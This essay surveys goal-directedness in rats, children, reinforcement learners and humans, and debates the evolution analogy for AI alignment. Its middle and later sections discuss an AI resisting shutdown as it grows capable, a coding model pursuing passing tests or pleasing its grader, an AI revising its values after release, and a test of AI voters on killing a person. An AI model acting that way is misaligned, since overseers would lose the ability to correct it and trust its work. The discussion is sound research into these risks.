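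Dickinson and others compared the schedules in 1983, first giving both groups of rats the same chance of food per press and then the same amount of food per minute. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on ratio schedules. Perez and Dickinson propose that goal-directed control depends on the correlation an animal experiences between how fast it responds and how fast rewards arrive. They explain the effect of long training in the same way, arguing that a practised rat presses so steadily that it has little chance to notice any correlation.

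Having a choice also helps keep behaviour goal-directed. Klossek and colleagues taught 42 children aged three and four to touch pictures of butterflies on a screen to play cartoon clips. Each of two butterflies played a different cartoon. Half of the children could choose between the butterflies, and the other half saw one at a time. The experimenters then played clips from one of the cartoons repeatedly. Finally, both butterflies appeared together for a minute, but touching them played no clips. The children who had been able to choose earlier preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon. The rest showed no such preference, although both groups had earned about ten clips of each cartoon.

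### Searching for habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long practice had the same effect on people as on rats. Volunteers pressed keys to earn two snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce such an effect, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists, and the experimenters then disconnected one wrist from the shock equipment. Students with 33 practice trials for each signal were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal than students with two.

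Two other teams also failed to find Tricomi's effect, but most of their participants kept working for the devalued snack after only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task forms habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They had 107 students earn pictures of gold and diamonds that were worth money, and then announced that gold would now cost them money. Nearly everyone pressed less for gold, and the length of training made no significant difference. The group that adjusted most strongly included 31 of the 55 students with one day of training and 40 of the 52 with three days, the opposite of what habit theory predicts.

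Students who still rated gold as relatively pleasant tended to adjust less, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the two earlier datasets. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so ineffective devaluation is probably not the whole explanation. But someone who keeps pressing may still want the outcome, or may not have understood that it has changed.

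Habits may also exist without showing up in the test. People forced to respond very quickly fall back on old habits, but with a little more time the same people act on their current goals. Another standard test reverses the rule so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, found that it was no better at detecting habits.

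### Two ways to learn a maze

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction. A *model-free* learner stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. A *model-based* learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses this to calculate the best action when it needs one.

Imagine a maze in which a rat starts at a fork. The left path leads to a room with sugar behind a door, and the right path leads to a room with grain behind a door. Sugar is worth 10 and grain is worth 6. A common model-free method, *Q-learning*, updates its estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the value of action *a* in situation *s* after every step:

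Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and "max" picks out the best action there. As before, α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards. The part in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one. Richard Sutton illustrated the idea with weather forecasts. On Tuesday, a forecaster can use the new forecast for Saturday to correct Monday's, without waiting until Saturday.

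If every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, repeated trips to the sugar have this effect:

| Trips to the sugar | Value of turning left | Value of opening the sugar door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | 9 | 10 |

The first trip raises only the value of opening the door. From the second trip on, some of that value passes back to the turn at the fork, which never earns a reward itself. By the same process, turning right ends up with a value of 5.4.

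Now suppose the rat eats sugar in its home cage and becomes ill, so that sugar is worth 0. At the fork, a model-free learner still has 9 stored for left and 5.4 for right, so it turns left. A model-based learner works out that left leads to sugar and turns right. Only the model-based learner passes the devaluation test. If the sugar were still behind its door, the model-free learner would need three more trips to the left before the stored value fell to 4.5, below the 5.4 for right, and it turned right.

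Rats seem able to store model-based knowledge even without a reward. In a 1929 experiment, some rats explored a maze with no food in it. Once food appeared at the end, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. The psychologist Edward Tolman took such results as evidence for a "cognitive map".

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that animals have both systems and follow whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning gives good results after little experience but is prone to errors, while stored values become accurate with practice. This would explain why Adams's rats changed with training. The two systems can also produce a mixture of behaviour. When a reward takes two actions in sequence, animals sometimes perform the first but omit the second because they no longer want the reward.

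The terms describe learning methods, and a large neural network could learn to plan internally even though its training method is model-free.

### Dretske and Butlin on learned purposes

The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning can give an animal's internal states a purpose. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the bird comes to peck when its visual system is in that state, partly because the state goes along with red pellets. According to Dretske, the state then has the purpose of indicating red pellets and amounts to a simple belief that they are there. The pecking is an action because thought controls it.

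Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, objects that Dretske's conditions would count some systems as agents even though they pursue nothing. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. After each training picture, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the correct label and adjusts the network's settings. The network develops an internal pattern for pandas, which comes to produce the answer "panda" because it occurs when the network is given pictures of pandas. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but, like a heart, it has a function and no goal.

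Butlin's amendment is that the learning must be *sensitive to instrumental value*. It has to use information about how the system's outputs change what the system encounters next, and to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. In the maze, Q-learning reinforces turning left because of where that turn leads. AlexNet's answer for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Several other systems help to show where Butlin draws the line:

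| System | Does it have goals, according to Butlin? | Would it pass a devaluation test? |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No: its answers do not affect its later inputs | There is no outcome to devalue |
| Q-learning Atari player | Yes: it learns moves that pay off later | Not if it only uses stored values |
| Bandit learner | No: its choices do not change its situation | Not if it only uses stored values |
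| Planner with a ready-made model | No: it has learned nothing | Yes, if someone updates the value of the outcome |
| Frozen policy | Yes, if it learned in the right way | Depends on what it learned |
| Supervised imitator of an agent | No: it only learned to match examples | Depends on what it copied |

The Atari player is a network from 2015 that reached human-level performance on Atari video games using screen pixels and changes in the score. A bandit learner, such as the earlier learner with options A and B, repeatedly chooses among options with different average rewards, like someone facing a row of slot machines. A frozen policy is one that engineers have stopped training but continue to use. Butlin counts it as an agent because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. The imitator might make the same moves, but its training rewarded only matching the recorded moves,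 whatever they led to.

The two verdicts often differ because they answer different questions. Butlin says his account is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habits, so a rat whose pressing has become a habit can still have a goal in his sense. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) adds that systems that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. This ability is much closer to what Adams and Dickinson were testing.

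### Whether the past matters

Dennett asked Dretske why learning is necessary for agency, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection between the world, an internal state and behaviour. One answer is that without this requirement, thermostats would count as agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests that an agent also needs some independence from the information used in its original design. However, he largely grants Dretske the point so that he can discuss other matters.

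Dennett's objection is a serious problem for the amended account too. Suppose a computer bred Atari players for high scores. No player would learn anything during its own existence, but it would have its moves because similar moves had led to high scores over whole games. If the Q-learning player has goals, it is hard to see why these players would lack them. One could reply that breeding uses only the final score and keeps no record of which moves led where. But Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a method that records only the total reward that followed an action and never represents where the action leads. The difference between this method and breeding seems too small to decide whether something has goals.

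Philosophers discuss "swampman", an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that it would not be an agent at first, because it has no history of learning. A chance replica of one of Adams and Dickinson's briefly trained rats would press the lever for sugar, and would press less after sugar had made it ill. Treating it as wanting sugar would help us predict its behaviour. The history matters more if we ask what the pressing is supposed to achieve, since the replica's behaviour has not been selected for anything.

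A rival view is that goals depend on how a system produces its behaviour now, for example by reasoning about outcomes. Butlin objects that this view has trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari player, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But a defender could accept this and say that an Atari player which relies only on stored values has very good habits but no goals. This view is better for predicting what a learner will do in new conditions. The Atari player and a planner may both have learned from the same score, but if the value of an outcome changes, only the planner can adjust without more training. The learner's history is useful but inconclusive evidence about its present mechanism.

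### Language models trained on long tasks

In 2022 Butlin concluded that language models trained only to predict text were not agents. When such a model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but during training its predictions had no effect on the text that came next. The model therefore had no chance to learn to choose words for their later effects. He thought a chatbot could become an agent if it could predict how a user would respond and evaluate where the conversation might go.

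If a model trained by reinforcement learning writes one answer and receives one reward, whether it meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as an action. If the whole answer is one action, the model is in the same position as a bandit learner. If each word is an action, earlier words change the input for later ones, and the reward at the end affects them all. This ambiguity disappears on long tasks in which a model writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. What the model does at one step affects what it sees at the next, and training strengthens the steps that led to success, so it meets Butlin's condition.

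That doesn't tell us which goal the model has. Butlin explains an agent's actions by their contribution to greater reward, so his explanations always refer to the selection target. A coding model might be trying to write working software, to pass the tests or to please whatever grades it, and all three could have earned the same reward. Its earlier training on human writing makes the goal even harder to identify, because a model that imitates people may also pick up their ways of planning.

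A devaluation test could help separate these possibilities. For example, researchers could tell a coding model that a set of tests is out of date and that nobody will use the results, then see whether it still tries to pass them without feedback. As with the students and the gold, a model that kept trying might be acting out of habit, might still want to pass the tests, or might not have understood or believed what it was told.

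A model can also fail to reach an outcome because it lacks the ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with measurements inside the model to address this problem. The tests change the layout of a grid without making the task harder, to check whether the agent behaves consistently. The researchers also look for information about the goal in the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Finding such information would show that the model represents something relevant to the goal. Testing whether that representation guides the model's actions would also require changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

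## Human beings: evolved for reproduction, with values of their own

In many Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together from infancy in small groups. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although nothing made them unsuitable as partners. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) attribute this to a mechanism that evolved to prevent incest. Inbreeding raises the risk that a child will inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, so people who avoided it left more healthy descendants. People can't see genetic relationships, so the mechanism appears to rely on how much time two people spent together in their first few years, and it dampens sexual interest accordingly. Constant companions in early childhood were often close relatives among our hunter-gatherer ancestors, but in the kibbutzim they were unrelated.

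The kibbutz children presumably knew that they were not related, but this did not remove their sexual aversion to each other. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less once its food made them ill, which was evidence that they had been pressing it for the food. By the same reasoning, people who still feel the aversion after learning that it serves no purpose were not avoiding each other for the sake of healthy offspring.

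### Adaptations and fitness

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. They argued against researchers who explained behaviour by looking for ways it raises fitness today. Such a researcher might suggest that kibbutz members prefer to marry strangers because strangers are easier to deceive, and then compare the number of children in marriages to strangers and in marriages within the kibbutz. Tooby and Cosmides object that anyone can construct such an account for any behaviour by adding enough special circumstances.

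Their own explanation refers only to the past. An *adaptation* is an inherited trait that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce, under conditions that recurred over many generations. It keeps working the same way even when conditions change. If it still promotes fitness, that is because present conditions happen to resemble past ones in the respects that matter. They later summed this up by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers".

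They did not deny that people have goals. Some psychological mechanisms use feedback to bring about a state that the brain represents, such as being warm or having a safe infant. The mistake is to think that because selection favours fitness, the organism must strive for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, brought the idea into discussions of AI in the 2000s. Some of his readers objected that the contrast between executing adaptations and pursuing fitness is false. They argued that organisms pursue the highest fitness they can expect by executing adaptations, just as a chess computer pursues a win by executing instructions, and that organisms fail when their expectations are out of date. On this view, someone who eats too much ice cream is in effect expecting a famine.

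As with the plankton and the lamp, one can explain away any failure to pursue a goal by supposing that the agent has a false belief. We can test that explanation by correcting the belief and seeing whether the agent then pursues the goal. Humans are the only species whose beliefs we can correct by simply explaining the facts. Many people know what sugar does to them, what contraceptives do and how genes spread, and their desires stay much the same.

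### Sugar, contraception and sperm donation

For most of human history, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable sources of calories, so a taste for them helped people survive. Ice cream combines sugar, fat and salt in amounts that no food available to our ancestors could match. Where calories are plentiful, the same taste can ruin someone's health and even reduce the number of children they have. Taste buds respond to certain molecules, and the brain learns to want more of whatever produced the response. Neither step depends on whether the food is good for the person. People enjoy the sweetness of diet cola even though they know it has almost no calories.

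People use contraception to have sex without having children. United Nations estimates for 2024 put the world's fertility rate at 2.2 to 2.3 children per woman. A population needs about 2.1 to stay stable in the long run. Many developed countries are below that, and in South Korea the rate has been under 1 since 2018.

Small families don't prove that parents are indifferent to fitness, because parents with two children can do more for each child than parents with six, and in some conditions might leave more descendants. Sperm donation is a clearer test of whether men pursue fitness, because donors don't bring up the children. Some donors have fathered hundreds. For a man who would otherwise have two children, fathering 200 more this way would multiply his offspring by about a hundred and take only a few appointments. Clinics limit the use of any one donor and couldn't accept everybody, but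 men are not competing fiercely for the available places.

### Why people did not evolve a desire for fitness

In the long run, selection favours something close to *inclusive fitness*, which counts both an individual's own offspring and those it helps relatives to have, weighted by how closely they are related. For example, a child carries half of a parent's genes and a niece carries a quarter, so helping a sister to raise two extra children counts as much as having one extra child. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked this out in 1964. Before anyone had the concept, nobody could inherit a stronger or weaker desire to maximise inclusive fitness, so selection had no differences in that desire to act on.

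An individual also could not easily have checked its own reproductive success, because the number of its descendants becomes clear only long after its death. Tooby and Cosmides add that fitness is, strictly, the expected result of a design rather than a property of an individual, and one person's actual children are a single, very noisy sample of it. Sexual species also have no single quantity to maximise, because sets of genes that reach the next generation by different routes can benefit from different behaviour. Hunger has none of these problems, since it guides what an animal does now.

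These points don't explain why people didn't evolve an overriding desire for as many grandchildren as possible, which would have required counting but no knowledge of genetics. Many people do want grandchildren, but they also want comfort, status and interesting work, and often choose these instead. Perhaps when sex reliably led to children, an extra desire for descendants had little effect on how many people had. Now that people can choose whether to have children, it might have a large effect, and if such a desire is partly heritable, it should become more common over many generations.

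### From apes to AI

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, used this history as a warning about AI. To *align* an AI system is to make it pursue what its developers intend. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will extend far beyond the situations it was trained on, and that its alignment will not. He calls this a "sharp left turn". Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

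1. Selection favoured genetic fitness in apes and produced drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that served it.
2. Those apes could not have pursued fitness deliberately, because they could not reason about it. Their behaviour therefore gave no indication of what they would do once they could.
3. Humans can reason about it, and they still eat and have sex for the old reasons. They also invented condoms.
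4. Training an AI system similarly favours behaviour that serves its developers' purpose. The system may behave well because of drives that merely coincide with that purpose during training.
5. When the system becomes much more capable, its skills will work in new situations, but nothing will pull its goals towards what the developers intended.

Soares defends the distinction between skills and goals in the last step. A system can learn the same lessons about accurate thinking from very different tasks, just as arithmetic works for both apples and pebbles. If it learns enough of them, it will be good at many things it never practised. But good reasoning is useful for almost any goal, so improving it does not favour the developers' goal over others. It may even undo their training. For example, a system trained to let them switch it off may start to resist as it becomes more capable, because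 it is more likely to notice that almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off.

Soares is not reassured that language models answer moral questions about as well as other questions, because knowing what someone wants is different from wanting it too. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but that we wouldn't expect a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence to be any more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up hunger and eat purely for the sake of fitness. He grants that human developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee the problem and change their training methods. He also says that he is stating his expectation of a sharp left turn, not arguing for it in full. The history of one species is weak evidence for a general law about minds, so his argument depends a good deal on how similar natural selection is to AI training.

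After some readers disputed even the claim about humans, Soares separated it from the claim about AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that did more for your fitness, and whether you would stop loving your children if they exchanged their genomes for silicon. Most people would say no to both. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, but here they agree with how people treat sperm banks.

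The stronger claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares admits this is more controversial. He reasons that two things that usually go together tend to separate when someone pursues one to an extreme. Parental love and the spread of genes coincided well enough on the savannah. A powerful AI with goals that resembled ours might likewise achieve them in ways that left out most of what we care about.

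### Pope: evolution shaped a learning process

Pope (2023) rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Evolution shaped the genetic instructions for a brain, including its reward circuits, but each person's values develop through learning within one lifetime. The reward circuits respond to things like sweetness and company, not to genetic fitness, so it would have been surprising if people had learned to value fitness from them.

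Pope also denies that humans are an example of what developers worry about, a system trained in one environment that behaves differently in another. He describes our ancestors and us as two "training runs" of the same kind of system. Each run starts from scratch on different data, which would naturally produce different results. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to love it from that experience, rather than by misapplying a taste for the foods our ancestors ate.

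Pope uses rough arithmetic to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species nearly all of that learning disappears when the animal dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, that is equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation, so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. (This assumes that an update to a brain carries as much information as a generation of selection, which Pope considers conservative.) Human abilities surged when culture began to preserve some of the learning that had been lost at death. AI training has no such loss to fix, because developers put most of their computing power into one large model and keep what it learns. To repeat evolution's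 result, they would have to give a learner inside their system about a billion times more computing power than the process that trains it, leave their own goals out of what it learns from, and let it run without supervision.

This is a strong reply to the idea that AI must repeat the sudden jump in human abilities, but it is less complete as a reply about goals. Someone who grew up without contraceptives and first obtains them at 30 changes her behaviour at once, in line with what she already wanted. A critic could also accept everything Pope says about brains and reply that it explains why Soares's premise, that people don't value fitness, is true. Pope's main claim is that this explanation does not extend to AI, because reward acts on a model directly. Direct reward removes one source of mismatch, but it does not guarantee a match. The rats in the devaluation experiments also learned from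 reward within one lifetime, and after long training they worked for food they no longer wanted.

How much this matters may depend on how people use AI. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) finds reasons for both reassurance and concern in an improved version of the evolutionary analogy. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI systems will work under close supervision or mostly on their own. An autonomous system that kept learning after its release would be more like a person and less like the finished models Pope mainly had in mind.

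### Sotala: fitness is how we measure selection

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, objects to the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness. Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder chooses by eye, and breeds from all 36 moths with two copies, 36 of the 48 with one and 8 of the 16 with none. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. Each pale copy produces an average of 45 new copies and each dark copy 32.5, so the pale variant has the higher fitness. The breeder selected for paleness, and fitness measures how strong that selection was.

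The trait that evolution favours can change. Pale moths were the norm in England until factory soot blackened the cities and dark ones did better, and pale ones recovered when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that evolution selects for particular traits at particular times. Humans were selected for sexual desire, care for children, curiosity, jealousy and much else, and by and large we still have these traits, so on this description we still pursue what selection favoured. He adds that people limited their families long before modern contraception, by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom they are an asset. Small modern families could therefore result from an old way of weighing children against other things. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children. He takes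 the other 78 per cent to have or want them, although some may have been undecided.

If so, the history of our species is mildly encouraging, because human drives have persisted through an enormous growth in human abilities. An AI system that its developers consistently trained to care about people, and about nothing else, might keep that goal even more reliably than people keep their mixture of goals.

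A weakness of the moth example is that a breeder has a preference and nature doesn't. Soot changed which colour was safer, but in clean and dirty air alike, a colour spread because moths that had it survived to reproduce. That reason stayed constant while the favoured colour changed. The evidence about family size is also weaker than it looks. Infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already been through pregnancy, which is dangerous and uses a great deal of energy. When effective contraception becomes available, family size does change.

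Another reply is that our drives are old, but some of them determine little about how we act. Breathing is almost the same thing as the drive to breathe, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. As people's knowledge grows, these drives can therefore lead to new behaviour. For most of history no one could have tried to eliminate a disease, and then within a short time people eliminated smallpox. Sotala answers that someone from the distant past would have understood the wish to eliminate a disease and might have cheered. He says we would generally be happy if an AI system extended its values to new situations in that way.

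That answer assumes that the original drives were good ones. Developers who try to train a system to care about people can only reward behaviour that looks caring to the person or program grading it. If they strengthened a desire for approval instead, it would be bad for that desire to persist unchanged.

### Cannell: humans are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell argues that critics of evolution's "design" examine the parts and ignore the results. Humans are so numerous that if a typical great ape species scores 1, we score more than 10,000. He credits our higher intelligence, which enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. If intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, he says, we should find the ruins of other intelligent species that died out, and we don't. He also thinks people try harder to have descendants than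 the talk of condoms suggests, since noble families cared about bloodlines and "be fruitful and multiply" is an old idea.

In the discussion below the essay, a critic replied that selection favours genes that increase their *relative* frequency, not their total number. Suppose carriers of a gene always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but the gene also harms everyone, so that once the whole species has it, each member leaves 30 per cent fewer than they otherwise would. The gene will spread to the whole species, because carriers do better at every stage. If each member originally left one offspring, each ends up leaving 1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77, and the population shrinks. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma. By the relative measure, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing, however many humans there are.

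Another commenter objected that a gene that reduced a population from a million to ten would have a perfect score by that measure if all ten carried it. Cannell dismissed the choice of measure as a nitpick, saying that humans are not a failure by any sensible measure. He also argued that selection acts on groups and whole species as well as on genes. The critic answered that selection among genes within a species has a far larger effect, and that one can make any process look successful by calling its most striking result the aim.

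The critic is right about the mechanism, as the shrinking population shows. But it is still fair to ask about population size, because people who fear AI usually worry about a catastrophe rather than a slight mismatch. The evidence for Cannell's argument is limited. We have only one case, which is still going on, and reliable contraception has been widely available for only a few generations. He acknowledges that we could not be discussing this if our species had already died out. The case also involves billions of people, whose individual eccentricities largely cancel out. In a later exchange, he compared a single AI system that suddenly took over the world to a medieval person who did so by magic, and estimated a 50 to 90 per cent chance that human reproduction would still do reasonably well in that person's world. He considered a takeover by a single system dangerous, but expected power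 to be spread among many systems.

### What would settle the dispute

The participants agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. None of them thinks people generally calculate their genetic fitness. Several of the disputes are about which two things to compare, so more data about humans would not resolve them.

| Question | Fact or choice of comparison? | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Did selection favour fitness, or particular traits? | Comparison: both descriptions fit the same history | Whether AI training resembles the broad description or the narrow one |
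| Are modern humans an old system in new conditions, or a newly trained one? | Mostly comparison | Whether AI systems keep learning after release |
| Are humans a success? | Comparison: total numbers, or what individuals choose | Whether the fear is extinction or imperfect service |
| Did contraception change how people weigh children against other things? | Fact | Family sizes before and after it arrived |
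| Do trained goals survive a large gain in ability? | Fact | Experiments on AI models |

The last question matters most for AI, and we can't answer it by studying evolution. Pope proposed a direct test. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent technical advances, and suggested picking random pairs from the 88 combinations to see whether the advance made the method work less well. He expected little interference, except for methods that depend on the details of a model's internal structure. Soares could accept that result without changing his mind, because he predicts a failure only after a much larger advance. This makes his view hard to test beforehand, which he admits is inconvenient.

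### Does the origin of a value count against it?

When people learn that their love of music or of their children evolved because it spread genes, they do not usually conclude that they should care about genes instead. Soares remarks that even if evolution could tell us what it had wanted, we would not particularly care. A value's past usefulness for reproduction is no reason to hold it, but whether it is a reason to doubt the value is a harder question.

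*Evolutionary debunking arguments* have two premises, that natural selection shaped some or all of our values and that selection does not track what is truly valuable. Their conclusion is that we are not justified in holding those values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. This does not show that the belief is false, and one species does grow there, but you have lost your reason for holding it, because the pill would have had the same effect whether or not the belief was true.

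The best-known version is the "Darwinian dilemma", which the philosopher Sharon Street published in 2006. It challenges *realists*, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. Street says that selection has greatly influenced what humans value, and asks realists how that influence is related to the independent truths. If there is no relation, our values could be even roughly correct only by an extraordinary coincidence, since selection could have pushed them in any direction. Realists might instead say that our ancestors survived because they recognised what is truly good. Street thinks this is poor science, because parents who cared for their children left more descendants simply because the children lived, and saying that such care is also truly good adds nothing to the explanation.

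A realist can reply that evolution and what is good are related in another way. David Enoch's version assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that value what helps them survive, so they will tend to value things that really are good, even though no ancestor ever detected goodness and no miracle occurred. The obvious objection is that this assumes a value judgement is true when the reliability of all such judgements is in question. Realists answer that we can't defend our eyesight without relying on our senses either, and some argue that debunking arguments would discredit far too many of our other beliefs.

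The comparison with eyesight seems to me to favour Street, up to a point.

This is because an ancestor who was wrong about where a cliff ended would have died whatever he valued, so selection favoured accurate eyes. There was no similar selection against being wrong about what is ultimately good. But this does not make every value equally doubtful. Someone in the kibbutz who felt it was wrong for two unrelated people from the same group to marry would have good reason to distrust that feeling after learning its origin. The judgement that severe pain is bad for the person who suffers it is much harder to dismiss in this way. Debunking arguments are most convincing when they target a particular value and leave others by which to judge it.

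Street still thought that some things matter, but she gave up realism for *constructivism*, the view that moral facts depend on what would follow from people's own values under some procedure, such as careful reflection. On this view, if evolution had given people different values, different things would have been right. Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism escapes the problem entirely, because reflection might lead people to abandon a value once they knew its evolutionary history, and because the case for constructivism itself depends on human judgement.

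### Debunking arguments and AI

Developers who want to align an AI system with human values must decide which values to use. Dale and Saad distinguish several possible targets, including what people actually prefer, the outcome of a fair procedure such as a vote, and what is morally right. Debunking arguments are relevant to all of them. They might show that some moral beliefs are unjustified, change what people prefer after thinking about it, or give a reason to exclude preferences that come from evolved hostility to outsiders. Even unsound arguments can matter, because they can reasonably make people less certain of their values and an AI system might find them convincing.

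A system that first met such arguments after its release might change its values in ways nobody had checked. Keeping it ignorant of them would be difficult, because the premises are scattered through ordinary writing about biology and ethics, and if it discovered the censorship, it might take that as a sign that the arguments were good. Training it to accept only the sound arguments is also risky. If it learned to reject prejudice against animals because that prejudice comes from an evolved loyalty to one's own group, it might go on to reject loyalty to friends and family. It might also apply the reasoning to its own values, since people shaped them for their own purposes.

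Dale and Saad think it safer for a system to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only with a high level of agreement. As a toy example, they describe three copies of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, adjusted to reason like a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the human belief that early death is bad is merely a product of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary. The safeguard would have worked if even one voted against. The proposal depends on different arguments misleading different members, but three copies of one model share nearly all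 of their training, so the same argument may mislead them all.

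## Simulated creatures that inherit their rewards

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which evolution determined what creatures found rewarding, and the creatures learned how to act from those rewards. As Pope pointed out, human brains also combine evolved rewards with learned behavior. In a simulation, researchers can read the inherited reward directly and rerun the same world with evolution or learning turned off.

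The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat, predators, walls, and trees to hide in. At each step a creature moved to a neighbouring square. It died if it ran out of energy and could reproduce once it had stored enough. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that this world had no predefined fitness score, and that a creature's fitness depended on everything that happened to it.

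Each creature had two small neural networks. The *evaluation network* turned what the creature sensed into a number for how good its situation was, and its genes fixed this network for life. The *action network* chose the creature's moves. Its starting settings also came from the genes, but learning changed them. After every move, the creature compared its new evaluation with the previous one, and became more likely to repeat the move in similar situations if the number had risen and less likely if it had fallen. A creature born with an evaluation network that gave a high number to being near plants would learn to walk towards them, while one born with a network that gave a low number would learn to avoid them and probably starve.

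Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived. Those with both evolution and learning lasted longest, those with only learning lasted almost as long, and those with only evolution died out much sooner. However, the 1991 paper had no statistical tests and left out many of the simulation's settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulated world in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps.

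| Population | Average survival in steps |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The original ranking held, but adding evolution to learning extended survival by only about 60 steps. The time limit may hide some of evolution's contribution, since the 1991 paper described effects that appeared over millions of steps. The design of the networks mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with both evolution and learning survived for 1,277 steps on average.

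### When good behaviour becomes innate

In early generations, the genes that made the evaluation network favour food hardly varied, presumably because creatures without them did not learn to eat. The genes for the action network's starting settings varied more. Later this reversed, because creatures were born with a tendency to approach food. Their survival no longer depended on valuing food, so the genes for valuing it began to vary.

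Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a version of the *Baldwin effect*, in which behaviour that ancestors had to learn becomes innate through ordinary selection. Learning keeps a creature alive while mutations supply parts of the behaviour, though what it learns does not enter its genes. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan had demonstrated the effect in 1987 with networks of 20 connections, for which only one of about a million combinations worked. Evolution without learning never found it. A network whose genes correctly fix ten connections has about a 62 per cent chance of finding it with 1,000 guesses at the other ten, so selection can favour genes that are only partly right.

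Ackley and Littman also described *shielding*, in which a good innate action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. A creature with these networks might walk up to a plant even though its evaluation network rates food as worthless or even bad, and an observer would naturally but wrongly conclude that it valued food. Because the creature keeps learning from its evaluations, it could unlearn the behaviour that kept its ancestors alive if it lived long enough.

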